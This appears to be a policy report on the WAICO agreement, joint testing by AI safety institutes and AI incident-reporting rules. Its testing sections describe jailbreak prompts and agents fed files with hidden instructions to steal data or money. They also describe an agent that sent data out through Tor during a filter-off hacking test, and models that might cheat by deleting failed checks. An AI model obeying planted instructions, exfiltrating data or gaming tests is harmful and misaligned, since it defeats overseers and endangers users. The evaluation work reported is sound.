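Each member has one vote. Under Article 7, the Council can take decisions only if at least two-thirds of all members are present, and it decides by consensus. If members can't reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can decide.

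With 29 members, two-thirds is 19⅓, so the quorum is 20. Two-thirds of 20 is 13⅓, so if all 20 vote, a decision needs 14 votes. Magliveras puts the number at 13, but 13 of 20 is only 65%. Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained and abstentions didn't count. The UN General Assembly treats only members who vote yes or no as "present and voting", and WAICO's rules of procedure will probably adopt the same definition.

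Under that definition, a proposal passes if it gets at least twice as many votes for as against, so abstentions make it easier to pass. If 8 of the 20 members abstained, 8 votes from the other 12 would be enough to pass a decision for an organisation of 29.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 50% |
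| 29 | 20 | 14 | 48% |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 47% |

As membership grows, the share in the last column approaches two-thirds of two-thirds, or about 44%. A minority of members can therefore commit the whole organisation when attendance is low.

Opponents can block a proposal by voting against it or by boycotting the meeting. If all 38 signatories were members and all voted, 13 votes against would defeat a proposal. If the same 13 stayed away, the 25 members present would be one short of a quorum. A boycott also stops everything else on the agenda, so it makes sense only when a group of states cares a great deal about one item.

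Many decisions will never reach a vote, but the possibility of one still affects the search for consensus, because a member that holds out alone knows that the others can eventually outvote it. How soon they can do so depends on who decides that every effort to reach consensus has been exhausted. If the chairperson decides, they could push the Council towards majority rule by allowing votes early, or give every member something close to a veto by delaying them for a long time.

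Magliveras is more worried about the organisation's first months. The agreement can enter into force with three members, which would make the quorum two, and he warns that one vote could then carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member present abstained, since one vote against one is a tie. A member willing to abstain would usually have let the decision pass by consensus anyway.

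More seriously, any two members of a three-member Council could outvote the third, or meet without it, while the Council was adopting its rules of procedure, financial regulations and scale of contributions. States that ratified a year later would join under rules they had never voted on, and might need two-thirds of a larger Council to change them. A charter can avoid this by letting the organisation start with a few members but postponing these decisions until, say, fifteen states have ratified.

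### Equal votes or reserved seats

China and Dominica, which has about 70,000 people, have equal votes in WAICO's Council. The IAEA's founders took more account of members' technical weight. All IAEA members have equal votes in its General Conference, which meets once a year, but a 35-seat Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions between meetings.

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, regardless of region. It then adds the most advanced member from each region that has none among the ten. In practice this produces 13 designated seats, which last a year and mostly go to the same countries each time. The General Conference elects the other 22 governors for two-year terms, under regional quotas.

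Each governor has one vote, and the board decides most questions by a simple majority, so the 22 elected members could outvote the 13 designated ones. The budget needs two-thirds of those present and voting, or 24 votes if all 35 take part, so the designated members can block it if they vote together. Otherwise, the designated seats mainly guarantee that the states with the most nuclear technology are always on the board.

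An AI testing body with such a board would almost certainly reserve seats for the United States and China. The next few choices would be harder. Britain would rank high on the skill of its institute, but lower on its number of leading developers or amount of computing power. Rankings in AI may also change faster than in nuclear technology, where a reactor programme takes decades to build. This makes the IAEA's yearly designation more attractive than naming the members in the treaty, as the UN Charter did in 1945 for the permanent members of the Security Council.

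The best argument for reserved seats is that the countries with the leading developers control access to those developers' models. It's hard to imagine the United States letting a majority of other states decide which American models to test and who sees the results. The main objection is that the states with guaranteed seats would be those whose companies were being examined, and they could steer the body away from awkward tests. Countries that only use the models would have to compete for the elected seats. The IAEA has had a similar conflict since the 1950s, because its designated governors include states with large nuclear industries.

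Equal votes can work for WAICO because its current work doesn't require any member to expose its companies to outside scrutiny. If the Council began voting on whose models to test, China would have the same reason as the United States to want more than one of the 38 votes.

### Contributions

Article 9 bases each member's yearly contribution on its class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The Council sets the scale and may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay.

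The UPU has ten contribution classes, ranging from 50 units down to 1, and an additional class of half a unit for the least developed countries. Each member pays a share of the budget equal to its units divided by the total units of all members.

Suppose WAICO had a budget of $10 million and 38 members, with China in the 50-unit class, four members at 20 units each, thirteen at 3 and twenty at half a unit. (These numbers are invented.) The units would total 179, each worth about $55,900. China would pay $2.8 million, or 28% of the budget, and each of the twenty poorest members would pay about $28,000.

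Magliveras finds it unclear why the founders chose the postal model. One possible reason is that it spreads the cost more evenly than the obvious alternative, the UN's own scale, which broadly follows national income. China pays about 20% of the UN's regular budget and the other 37 signatories together pay something like 6%, so the same proportions within WAICO would leave China paying roughly three quarters of the budget. The founders would have good reason to avoid this if they wanted WAICO to look multilateral.

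Poor members would make up the difference. A country at the UN's minimum rate would owe WAICO $28,000 a year in the example, but less than $400 if the UN's proportions applied. For this reason, the Council may use its power to consider members' capacity to pay.

Using an existing scale also lets the founders avoid arguing over contributions, at least for a while. The Asian-Pacific Postal Union (APPU) based its members' contributions on their Universal Postal Union classes until 2018. According to APPU's *Development of Financial Contributions System* (2025), its members then wanted a "sustainable, fair and equitable" system of classes, and the union was still working on one seven years later.

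A charter can include another body's contribution scale without the rules that enforce it. The UPU's *General Regulations* contain a separate article on automatic sanctions. A member that falls far enough behind on its payments and won't accept a repayment plan loses its vote. WAICO's Council could add a similar rule to its financial regulations, although members that expected to pay late might vote against it.

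### Donations

WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals, international organisations and governments, and can earn revenue from joint projects. Magliveras interprets the provision on joint projects to mean that WAICO may sell services. The Council must approve each contribution, which must not restrict or distort WAICO's purposes.

He presumes that "governments" here means governments outside the organisation. Sytnik reads the clause more broadly, as covering voluntary money from any state. The difference could matter more than the scale of contributions, because if members can volunteer extra money, China could pay 28% of the dues and still provide most of the organisation's income.

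Sytnik notes that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share of funding and requires neither a public register of receipts nor a procedure for conflicts of interest. If an AI company paid for the unit that drafts WAICO's technical standards, the Council would have to judge whether this distorted the organisation's purposes, perhaps without knowing what else the company had paid for. The UN's scientific panel also depends on voluntary funding, but the General Assembly required states and companies to make their contributions public.

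A cap of 10% of income per donor would prevent an organisation with small dues and one generous supporter from growing. Without a cap, though, donors may gain too much influence. Most of the WHO's income is voluntary and much of that is tied to particular programmes, so donors have a large say in which diseases get attention. Unlike a cap, a public register would turn no money away, and it would let members see when one donor was becoming indispensable.

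### How many ratifications

The WAICO agreement enters into force once any three states ratify it (Article 15). Founders usually require more ratifications, and many require ratification by particular states.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute (1956) | 18, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States | In force in July 1957, nine months after it opened for signature |
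| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All of 44 named states | Still not in force |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Five, including at least three members of the Council of Europe | No ratifications by August 2026, according to Magliveras |
| WAICO agreement (2026) | Any three | China and Russia approved it in November 2026 |

The IAEA's rule required at least three of the five countries that then led in nuclear technology to join before the agency could start, so no single one of them could stop it.

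The test-ban treaty can't enter into force until 44 listed countries have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it. These are the countries that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. At the end of 2023, ratifications from nine of the 44 were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea hadn't signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification that November. The treaty was therefore not in force, although more than 170 other states had ratified it.

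Such a rule is hard to meet. If each of 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be about 10% (0.95⁴⁴). If the rule required only three of five such states, the chance would be 99.9%. Real governments don't decide independently, which can make the rule even harder to meet. India and Pakistan watch each other, as do the United States and China, so one government's refusal gives another an excuse to refuse.

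The list was long because a ban on nuclear tests is worth much less to a state if its rival stays out, and few governments wanted to be bound first. An agreement that obliged developers to withhold dangerous models would face a similar problem. Joint testing would face it much less, because ten institutes can learn from one another even if an eleventh stays out.

A treaty can also do some good before it enters into force. The signatories of the test-ban treaty set up a preparatory commission in 1996, which has built and run most of the planned network of stations that monitor for nuclear explosions. These stations detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. But the treaty's on-site inspections can't begin until it is in force. Founders of an AI body could also set up a preparatory commission to start work on test methods while parliaments considered any binding duties on developers.

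The number of ratifications a treaty requires does not fully explain a slow start. The Council of Europe's convention needs only five, yet Magliveras found that it had none almost two years after it opened for signature. WAICO's low threshold mattered because two large signatories wanted to move quickly.

### Whether WAICO is in force

China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, less than four months after the signing (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and described the organisation as still being set up, the Chinese financial outlet Yicai reported.

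Russia followed within two weeks. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement, and the foreign ministry was to notify China, according to an 18 November report by Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site. *Acceptance* has the same legal effect as ratification but often lets a government avoid a parliamentary vote.

These are the only two publicly known approvals, and Article 15 requires three. Klerk.ru, a Russian site for accountants, nevertheless dates the agreement's entry into force to 26 November 2026. It gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two. A third state could also have ratified with little publicity. The Chinese government could confirm whether the agreement is in force because, as its *depositary*, it keeps the original text and records each ratification. As of early December 2026, the safest description of WAICO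 is a treaty organisation with 38 signatories and two known approvals, whose entry into force is unconfirmed.

WAICO held what Tehran Times calls its first summit in Beijing in November. The newspaper's account mostly covers Iran's contribution, including the proposed ethics department. An Iranian official said that some member states had received the idea well, but the account doesn't mention a vote or any decision by the meeting. If fewer than three states had ratified by then, the delegates couldn't have acted as the Council, and the Council would later have had to approve anything they agreed on.

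### Leaving and settling disputes

Article 17 lets a member leave WAICO by giving at least a year's written notice. The member still owes whatever it owed before, including its contributions.

A notice period is partly a last chance to negotiate. The UPU also requires a year's notice. In October 2018 the United States announced that it would leave because, in its view, the union's rates let Chinese sellers post small parcels to American customers too cheaply. The following September the members agreed at a congress to let countries set more of their own rates, and the United States stayed. They could hardly have organised that congress if the notice period had been a month.

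The duty to pay is weaker in practice than in the treaty text. The United States gave the WHO a year's notice in January 2025 and left a year later without paying contributions that the WHO said were due. A body can refuse to readmit a state that owes it money, but it cannot force the state to pay.

A testing body would need a more careful exit clause than WAICO's. A member that had given notice would normally keep its rights for the whole year, including access to unpublished test results, even if it was leaving over a dispute with the others. Founders could suspend its access to new confidential results from the day of the notice and require it to return or destroy those it already had, but it would still know any methods it had learned. Incident warnings should probably continue during the notice period and after the member leaves, since the remaining members would not benefit from an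 attack on its hospitals.

A WAICO member with a grievance can ask for consultations instead of leaving, but the agreement has no compulsory arbitration, as Sytnik points out. The UPU's regulations include an arbitration procedure, and the IAEA's Statute sends disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice if negotiation fails and the parties haven't agreed on another method. States often resist such clauses, and some join treaties only on condition that the clause doesn't apply to them. The lack of compulsory arbitration or a court may never matter for an organisation that mostly runs training courses.

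It could matter if WAICO took on more contentious work. Suppose 26 of 38 members attended a Council meeting and voted 18 to 8 to accept a large donation from an AI company. The eight might argue that the money would distort WAICO's purposes, which Article 9 forbids. They could request consultations, but the members they consulted would include the 18 who had outvoted them, and no outside judge could rule on what "distort" means. They would have to accept the decision, find enough allies to reverse it, or give a year's notice of withdrawal.

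## How institutes from several countries test the same AI model

The Network's institutes have published the results of three joint tests since November 2024. In all three, they cared more about learning how to test together than about the models' scores. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published joint test as of October 2026.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tests | Languages |
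|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | Llama 3.1 405B | Public benchmarks in maths, reading and general knowledge | 14, in one benchmark |
| Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (hacking) | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 699 prompts, many asking for harmful help; 40 hacking tasks; 13,000 hacking-related prompts | 10, in the language tests |
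| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (hacking) | Unnamed: two in each part, plus two as graders | 156 tasks on leaks and fraud; 119 hacking tasks | 9, in the leak and fraud tests |

### Three scores for one model

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart. Easy benchmarks were enough because the pilot was a trial of the testing procedure.

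On school maths problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. All three teams had given it eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. To find the cause of the gap, they exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways and that they had set different limits on the length of an answer. A limit that is too short can cut the model off before it states the right number, and it then gets no credit. After the teams aligned their settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

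The reading benchmark produced a larger gap, and this time a bug was not the cause. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in America's. The American team had asked the model for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave only basic instructions. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability, with extra safeguards required above 80, only the American result would have triggered them. The institutes concluded that testers should document such choices, and they discussed registering methods in advance.

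The American team also ran the general-knowledge questions in 14 languages. Llama did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the team had written its worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap. The exercise did not establish whether Llama was dangerous, because skill at school maths is not a threat.

### The steps of a joint test

The institutes followed a fuller procedure for the language tests of February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three questions they began with: whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, whether a model that refuses a request is still helpful or just says no, and whether another AI model can grade the answers as reliably as people can.

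The institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, so they didn't need a developer's permission. They took 699 English prompts from existing collections. Many were requests for help with crimes, plagiarism or invading someone's privacy, and 251 tested resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore then ran small trials to choose the settings and wrote a guide for graders. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't help anyone do harm.

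Translating the prompts into nine other languages, partly by machine and checked by native speakers, produced more than 6,000 new prompts and some odd problems. One prompt about copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute was judging the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where Eliot's copyright had expired in 2016, so the prompt did not work as a test of copyright compliance.

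Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, an open-source testing program. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones to see whether a different computing set-up affected the answers.

An AI judge graded every answer, and then people at the institutes graded the answers in languages they knew. Where the two disagreed, the human grade was final. They disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The AI judge accepted this because of the warning, and the human grader rejected it. An institute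 that relied on the judge alone would probably have overstated how safe the models were.

On average, human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptance rates in most languages were somewhat lower than in English, by at most about 15 percentage points. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. Surprisingly, privacy answers were worse in English than in the best other language, by 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. When the models refused, they generally gave a reason or suggested a legal alternative in every language, though graders found the Farsi explanations weaker than the English ones.

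Finally, the institutes published the results. They named the two models but didn't reveal which model got which score. This spared the companies some embarrassment, but a hospital choosing between the models couldn't tell which was safer. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a summary released in Paris, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also warned readers not to infer that either model was unsafe or fit for release. The warning was sensible because the scores came from a single run per language, few people had checked one another's grading, and the prompts came from published collections that a developer might have used in training.

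In the hacking part of the exercise, Britain tested Mistral Large on a public benchmark called Cybench and on a French government one, with ten attempts at each task. All the institutes used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and agreed on their prompts beforehand, which spared them the investigation the pilot had required. Their summary included no scores, so outsiders learned more about how to organise such a test than about the model's abilities.

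### Testing agents

Testing an agent is harder because graders have to check everything it does as well as its final answer. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2025 exercise, in which the institutes gave two agents simulated tools, such as programs for sending email or moving money. In some tasks, the request was openly harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but the agent had to read a file containing hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group of requests was innocent but vague, such as one to send a document to someone who shares a name with another contact.

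Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average across the nine languages, and Model B passed 23%. These rates are much lower than in the earlier language tests, although the models and tasks were different. They also reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent failed a vague but innocent task if it leaked something, refused to help or couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks because they couldn't carry them out.

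A model can also pass a safety test because it is not capable enough to carry out the harmful request. On tasks about leaking sensitive information, Model B passed 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which analysed the Farsi results, suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. The institute expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

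Small samples limit the comparisons further. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so many of the gaps between languages could be chance. Some agents also seemed to notice that the tools were fake. One applied for an American social security number under an identity it had invented, while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly. It is unclear whether the agent would have refused if it had thought the application was real.

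The two AI judges did worse than before. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Both were usually too lenient, and they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

In the hacking part, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models on 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from a benchmark called Intercode. They ran each task ten times and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most, while rewording the instructions, removing a tool or doubling the amount of text an agent could process made little difference.

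On about half of the Intercode tasks, the model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so its score depends on how the attempts are combined. A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). One institute could therefore report 20% and another 89% for the same behaviour. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying.

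Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open, which caused four of the agent's ten attempts to fail. The institutes also made a mistake in their report. Its detailed analysis shows that Model E did worse when they raised its *temperature*, a setting that makes output more random, while Model F was hardly affected. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the swapped version. Outsiders can't check which version is right by rerunning the test, because the institutes didn't name the models.

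The United States took no part in the agent exercise, the last one published, but it stayed in the Network. The testers used a version of Cybench that the American centre had written, and five months later the centre hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego. In February 2026 NIST said the centre would continue to argue for American interests and rigorous measurement in the Network's discussions. It is unknown whether the United States would join another joint test.

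### From San Diego to the first guidance document

In San Diego in December 2025, the members began writing down what they agreed on. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should choose settings that suit the purpose, since finding the best a model can do requires a different set-up from measuring its everyday performance. They should check for faults, for instance by reading transcripts. They should also report each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. Headline findings should make sense to non-specialists.

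Few scientists would object to these rules, but the institutes had broken some of them. In the pilot, for example, Singapore's scores came without a margin of error.

The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation needs a *risk model*, meaning an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm
- what to test first when money and staff are short
- which methods and findings to share
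- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, instead of the model alone

Three institutes have since published answers to some of these questions, according to UK AISI. France's institute advises evaluators to ask first which decision a result could change, and to start with quick tests that show whether a longer one is worthwhile. Singapore's recommends realistic environments for testing complete systems. Canada's favours openness, except about details that would help attackers or let developers train their models on the test.

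In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, a more detailed but narrower guide. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests on models and use software to grade the answers.

The Network's most useful advice may be about elicitation. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts, and 20–30% that the evaluator doesn't look at until the final test. When questions are scarce, this makes the final result less precise. If the institutes had divided the 156 agent tasks this way, they would have had about 40 left for the final test, and the margin of error would have grown from 8 percentage points to about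 15. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in each set matters more.

The joint exercises had shown why evaluators should also watch for cheating, keep full logs, and compare the AI judge's grades with human ones on a representative sample. A model might cheat, for example, by finding the answers online or deleting a check it has failed.

The Network's document doesn't cover tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, or the interpretation of results. It refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. The document therefore doesn't cover most of what the institutes tested in their last two exercises.

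### Who gets a model before release

The first two joint exercises used models that anyone could download. Access to unreleased models has depended on separate arrangements between developers and individual governments. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the two companies signed non-binding agreements in August 2024 to give the American institute their models before and after release. Earlier that year, the British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. By November, the two institutes had tested an Anthropic model together, according to Hersey (2024) in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*. The Network's other members had no part in these agreements.

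Such arrangements are fragile, as the American request of September 2026 showed when it temporarily ended Britain's early access. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that US officials argued the United States should check the systems first because the developers were American, and that the companies did not object. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1 (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*).

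The administration reversed its request in October. American developers are free to share models with Britain without defying the administration, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. They don't have to share them, because Britain's testing system is voluntary, although its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, hasn't ruled out a law (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). In an interview carried by NDTV Profit, Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models.

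The American argument was about which institute tests first, which a charter could address directly. It could give the developer's home institute, say, ten working days alone with a model, then give partner institutes access before release. The home government would keep its priority but could no longer use it to delay the others indefinitely. It could still invoke national security, but it would have to do so openly. Developers would dislike the wait, particularly if a competitor in a country outside the agreement didn't have to wait.

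Ten institutes probably don't all need the model itself. Those without access could write tasks for an institute that has it and receive the results. The agent exercise used a similar arrangement, in which Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and Singapore ran them. Sharing tasks instead of the model limits the places it could leak from. But Kenya would have to trust that the institute running its tasks had made a serious effort, and it couldn't follow up a suspicious result without asking for another run.

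### Secrets, computing and publication

Testers with early access may hold two kinds of dangerous information: the developer's trade secrets and a list of harmful things the model can do. A charter should specify who may see each kind and how long the developer has to fix a flaw before other members hear about it. A short delay seems reasonable if the model is unreleased, but other governments need the warning sooner if it is already in use.

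Testing can also be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute can switch off developers' built-in filters, and did so in July 2026 for hacking tests that also gave agents internet access. On 28 July its security staff received an alert that data was leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs over four days but found no resulting real-world harm, eWeek reported. If several countries had run the test jointly, they would have needed to know who could stop it and who would pay for any damage. A charter could also set minimum security standards for every institute that receives a model with its filters off.

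So far, the institutes that led the joint exercises have also supplied most of the computing. Adan and colleagues found that Singapore and Britain each led part of all three exercises and ran models in every one, while Kenya and Canada had no documented runs. They argue that Kenya contributed real expertise but had little control over its use. Kenya's tasks ran on Singapore's platform under Singapore's scoring rules, and the AI judges were particularly unreliable in Kiswahili. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

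The recommendation has merit, especially for languages the leading institutes don't know well. But Canada is rich and was in much the same position as Kenya, so poverty can't fully explain the division of work. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the published records don't show whether either country chose its role.

The cost of computing may not be the main obstacle to tests of this size. At the standard settings, one model could use at most about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on all 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, that would cost about $6,000. Testing the largest models, or repeating the test with many different settings, would cost more. A small common fund could cover much of this cost, but skilled staff are harder to share.

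The institutes' overall budgets differ much more. The American centre receives $10 million a year, which press estimates put at a sixth or an eighth of the British budget, implying $60–80 million for Britain. Bloomberg, in the report carried by NDTV Profit, calls the British institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most powerful models. If members paid in proportion to these budgets, Britain would pay at least six times as much as the United States, whose companies build many of those models. Charging developers for tests instead could make institutes reluctant to upset their customers.

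A charter also needs a rule on publication, because the members' positions differ widely. Without a rule, the most cautious member effectively decides for everyone. The American centre has been under orders since June 2026 not to publish its assessments, while Canada's institute argues for openness. Kenya's staff co-authored the reports on the last two exercises, but Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the agent tests or reuse the material. They also found that none of the commercial programmes that give researchers access to models or computing publishes its rules on what those researchers may publish. A charter could let each participant publish its own analysis after a fixed period, with dangerous details removed.

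### Whether one country accepts another's results

The Network's mission statement and guidance do not oblige members to accept each other's test results. Its founders planned common approaches to interpreting tests, which would have been a step toward mutual acceptance, but the 2026 guidance does not cover interpretation. A developer that wants to satisfy several governments may therefore have to go through similar tests several times.

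Chemical regulators have solved part of this problem. Since 1981, OECD countries have had to accept one another's laboratory data on chemical safety if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and standards of good practice. Government inspectors check the laboratories. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.

AI institutes could adopt the same division. Britain might accept Japan's logs and scores for a hacking test but make its own decision about the risk. The pilot suggests that this can work when institutes set the test conditions in advance, since the three maths scores were within 2 percentage points of one another. It also suggests that accepting a score alone would be unwise, because the reading scores differed by more than 9 points even though no team had made a mistake.

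Some results wouldn't transfer between countries even under a perfect protocol. Evidence that safeguards work in English is weak evidence that they work in Kiswahili, and an answer that is lawful in Canada may be unlawful elsewhere. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on which provider runs it. An agreement to accept results would therefore have to identify the exact model version and settings, and acceptance would have to lapse when the developer changed the model substantially.

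The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be reproducible and soundly designed, and to show how far their results apply outside the test. Tests by Network institutes could meet these criteria too. If the AI Office accepted the ones that did, developers would have a practical reason to cooperate with joint tests, because one test could replace several.

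## Deciding which AI incidents must be reported

A joint test can show that a model is able to break into computers, but governments also need to know when one has done so. A rule requiring such incidents to be reported must define which ones count. A definition that is too broad produces so many reports that officials overlook the serious ones, while one that is too narrow leaves out near misses, which could have warned officials before anyone got hurt.

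*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a reporting rule could easily produce too many reports or too few. Thousands of people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of people who had not consented, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. If every image were a separate incident, an office that spent one minute on each report would need 112 people working around the clock to keep up with that rate. If an image counted only when it did severe harm on its own, the office might receive no reports at all.

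Experience in American hospitals suggests that narrow definitions miss many harmful events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that when government inspectors asked hospitals about 266 cases of patient harm, 49% were missing from the hospitals' own reporting systems. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. The hospitals were also no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm, so recording fewer events had not helped them focus on the most serious ones. AI developers may well miss more, because they do not have the injured person in front of them as hospitals do.

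### What current rules count as an incident

The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident is the broadest in common use. The conference slides *Operationalizing AI Governance Before the Incident* give it as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Because a series of events can be one incident, the Grok images could go into a single report. The OECD classifies hazards, such as near misses, separately.

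In 2025 the OECD added 29 criteria for describing an incident, including when it happened, how severe the harm was, whom it affected and what the AI system was doing. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* presents them as a global benchmark that countries can adapt to their own laws. Common fields matter because a search for incidents involving a particular model will miss any report that doesn't name it. Reporting to the OECD is voluntary, so the framework sets no deadlines.

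The EU's AI Act is binding and narrower. Article 3(49) defines a *serious incident* as one that leads to any of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must report a serious incident to a national authority. The report is usually due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights. The provider may send an incomplete report first. However, EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone most rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August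 2028, so Article 73 will apply to few systems at the end of 2026.

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the accompanying code of practice as voluntary guidance for demonstrating compliance. The code sets reporting deadlines in days and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents that signatories must report, with a limit of five days. Signatories must also update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

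California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, matters because many leading developers have their headquarters there. It covers *critical safety incidents*, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. One category is *catastrophic* harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

| Rules | What triggers a report | What the report contains | Deadline | Status, December 2026 |
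|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions and framework | Any harm; hazards separately | 29 criteria | None | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Four kinds of serious harm | Not listed in the Act | 2, 10 or 15 days | Mostly waiting for the high-risk rules |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The same four | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU code of practice | The same four, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence, response, root cause | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | In use by signatories |
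| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after theft or loss of control of a model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether the model was in internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |

Most of these triggers apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues note that a developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but never learn whether the person built it. They identify one exception in SB 53, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The EU code's cybersecurity breach category is arguably similar, because the theft of a model's *weights* (its trained parameters) is reportable by itself. The code also calls for data on related near misses, but only in reports on serious incidents.

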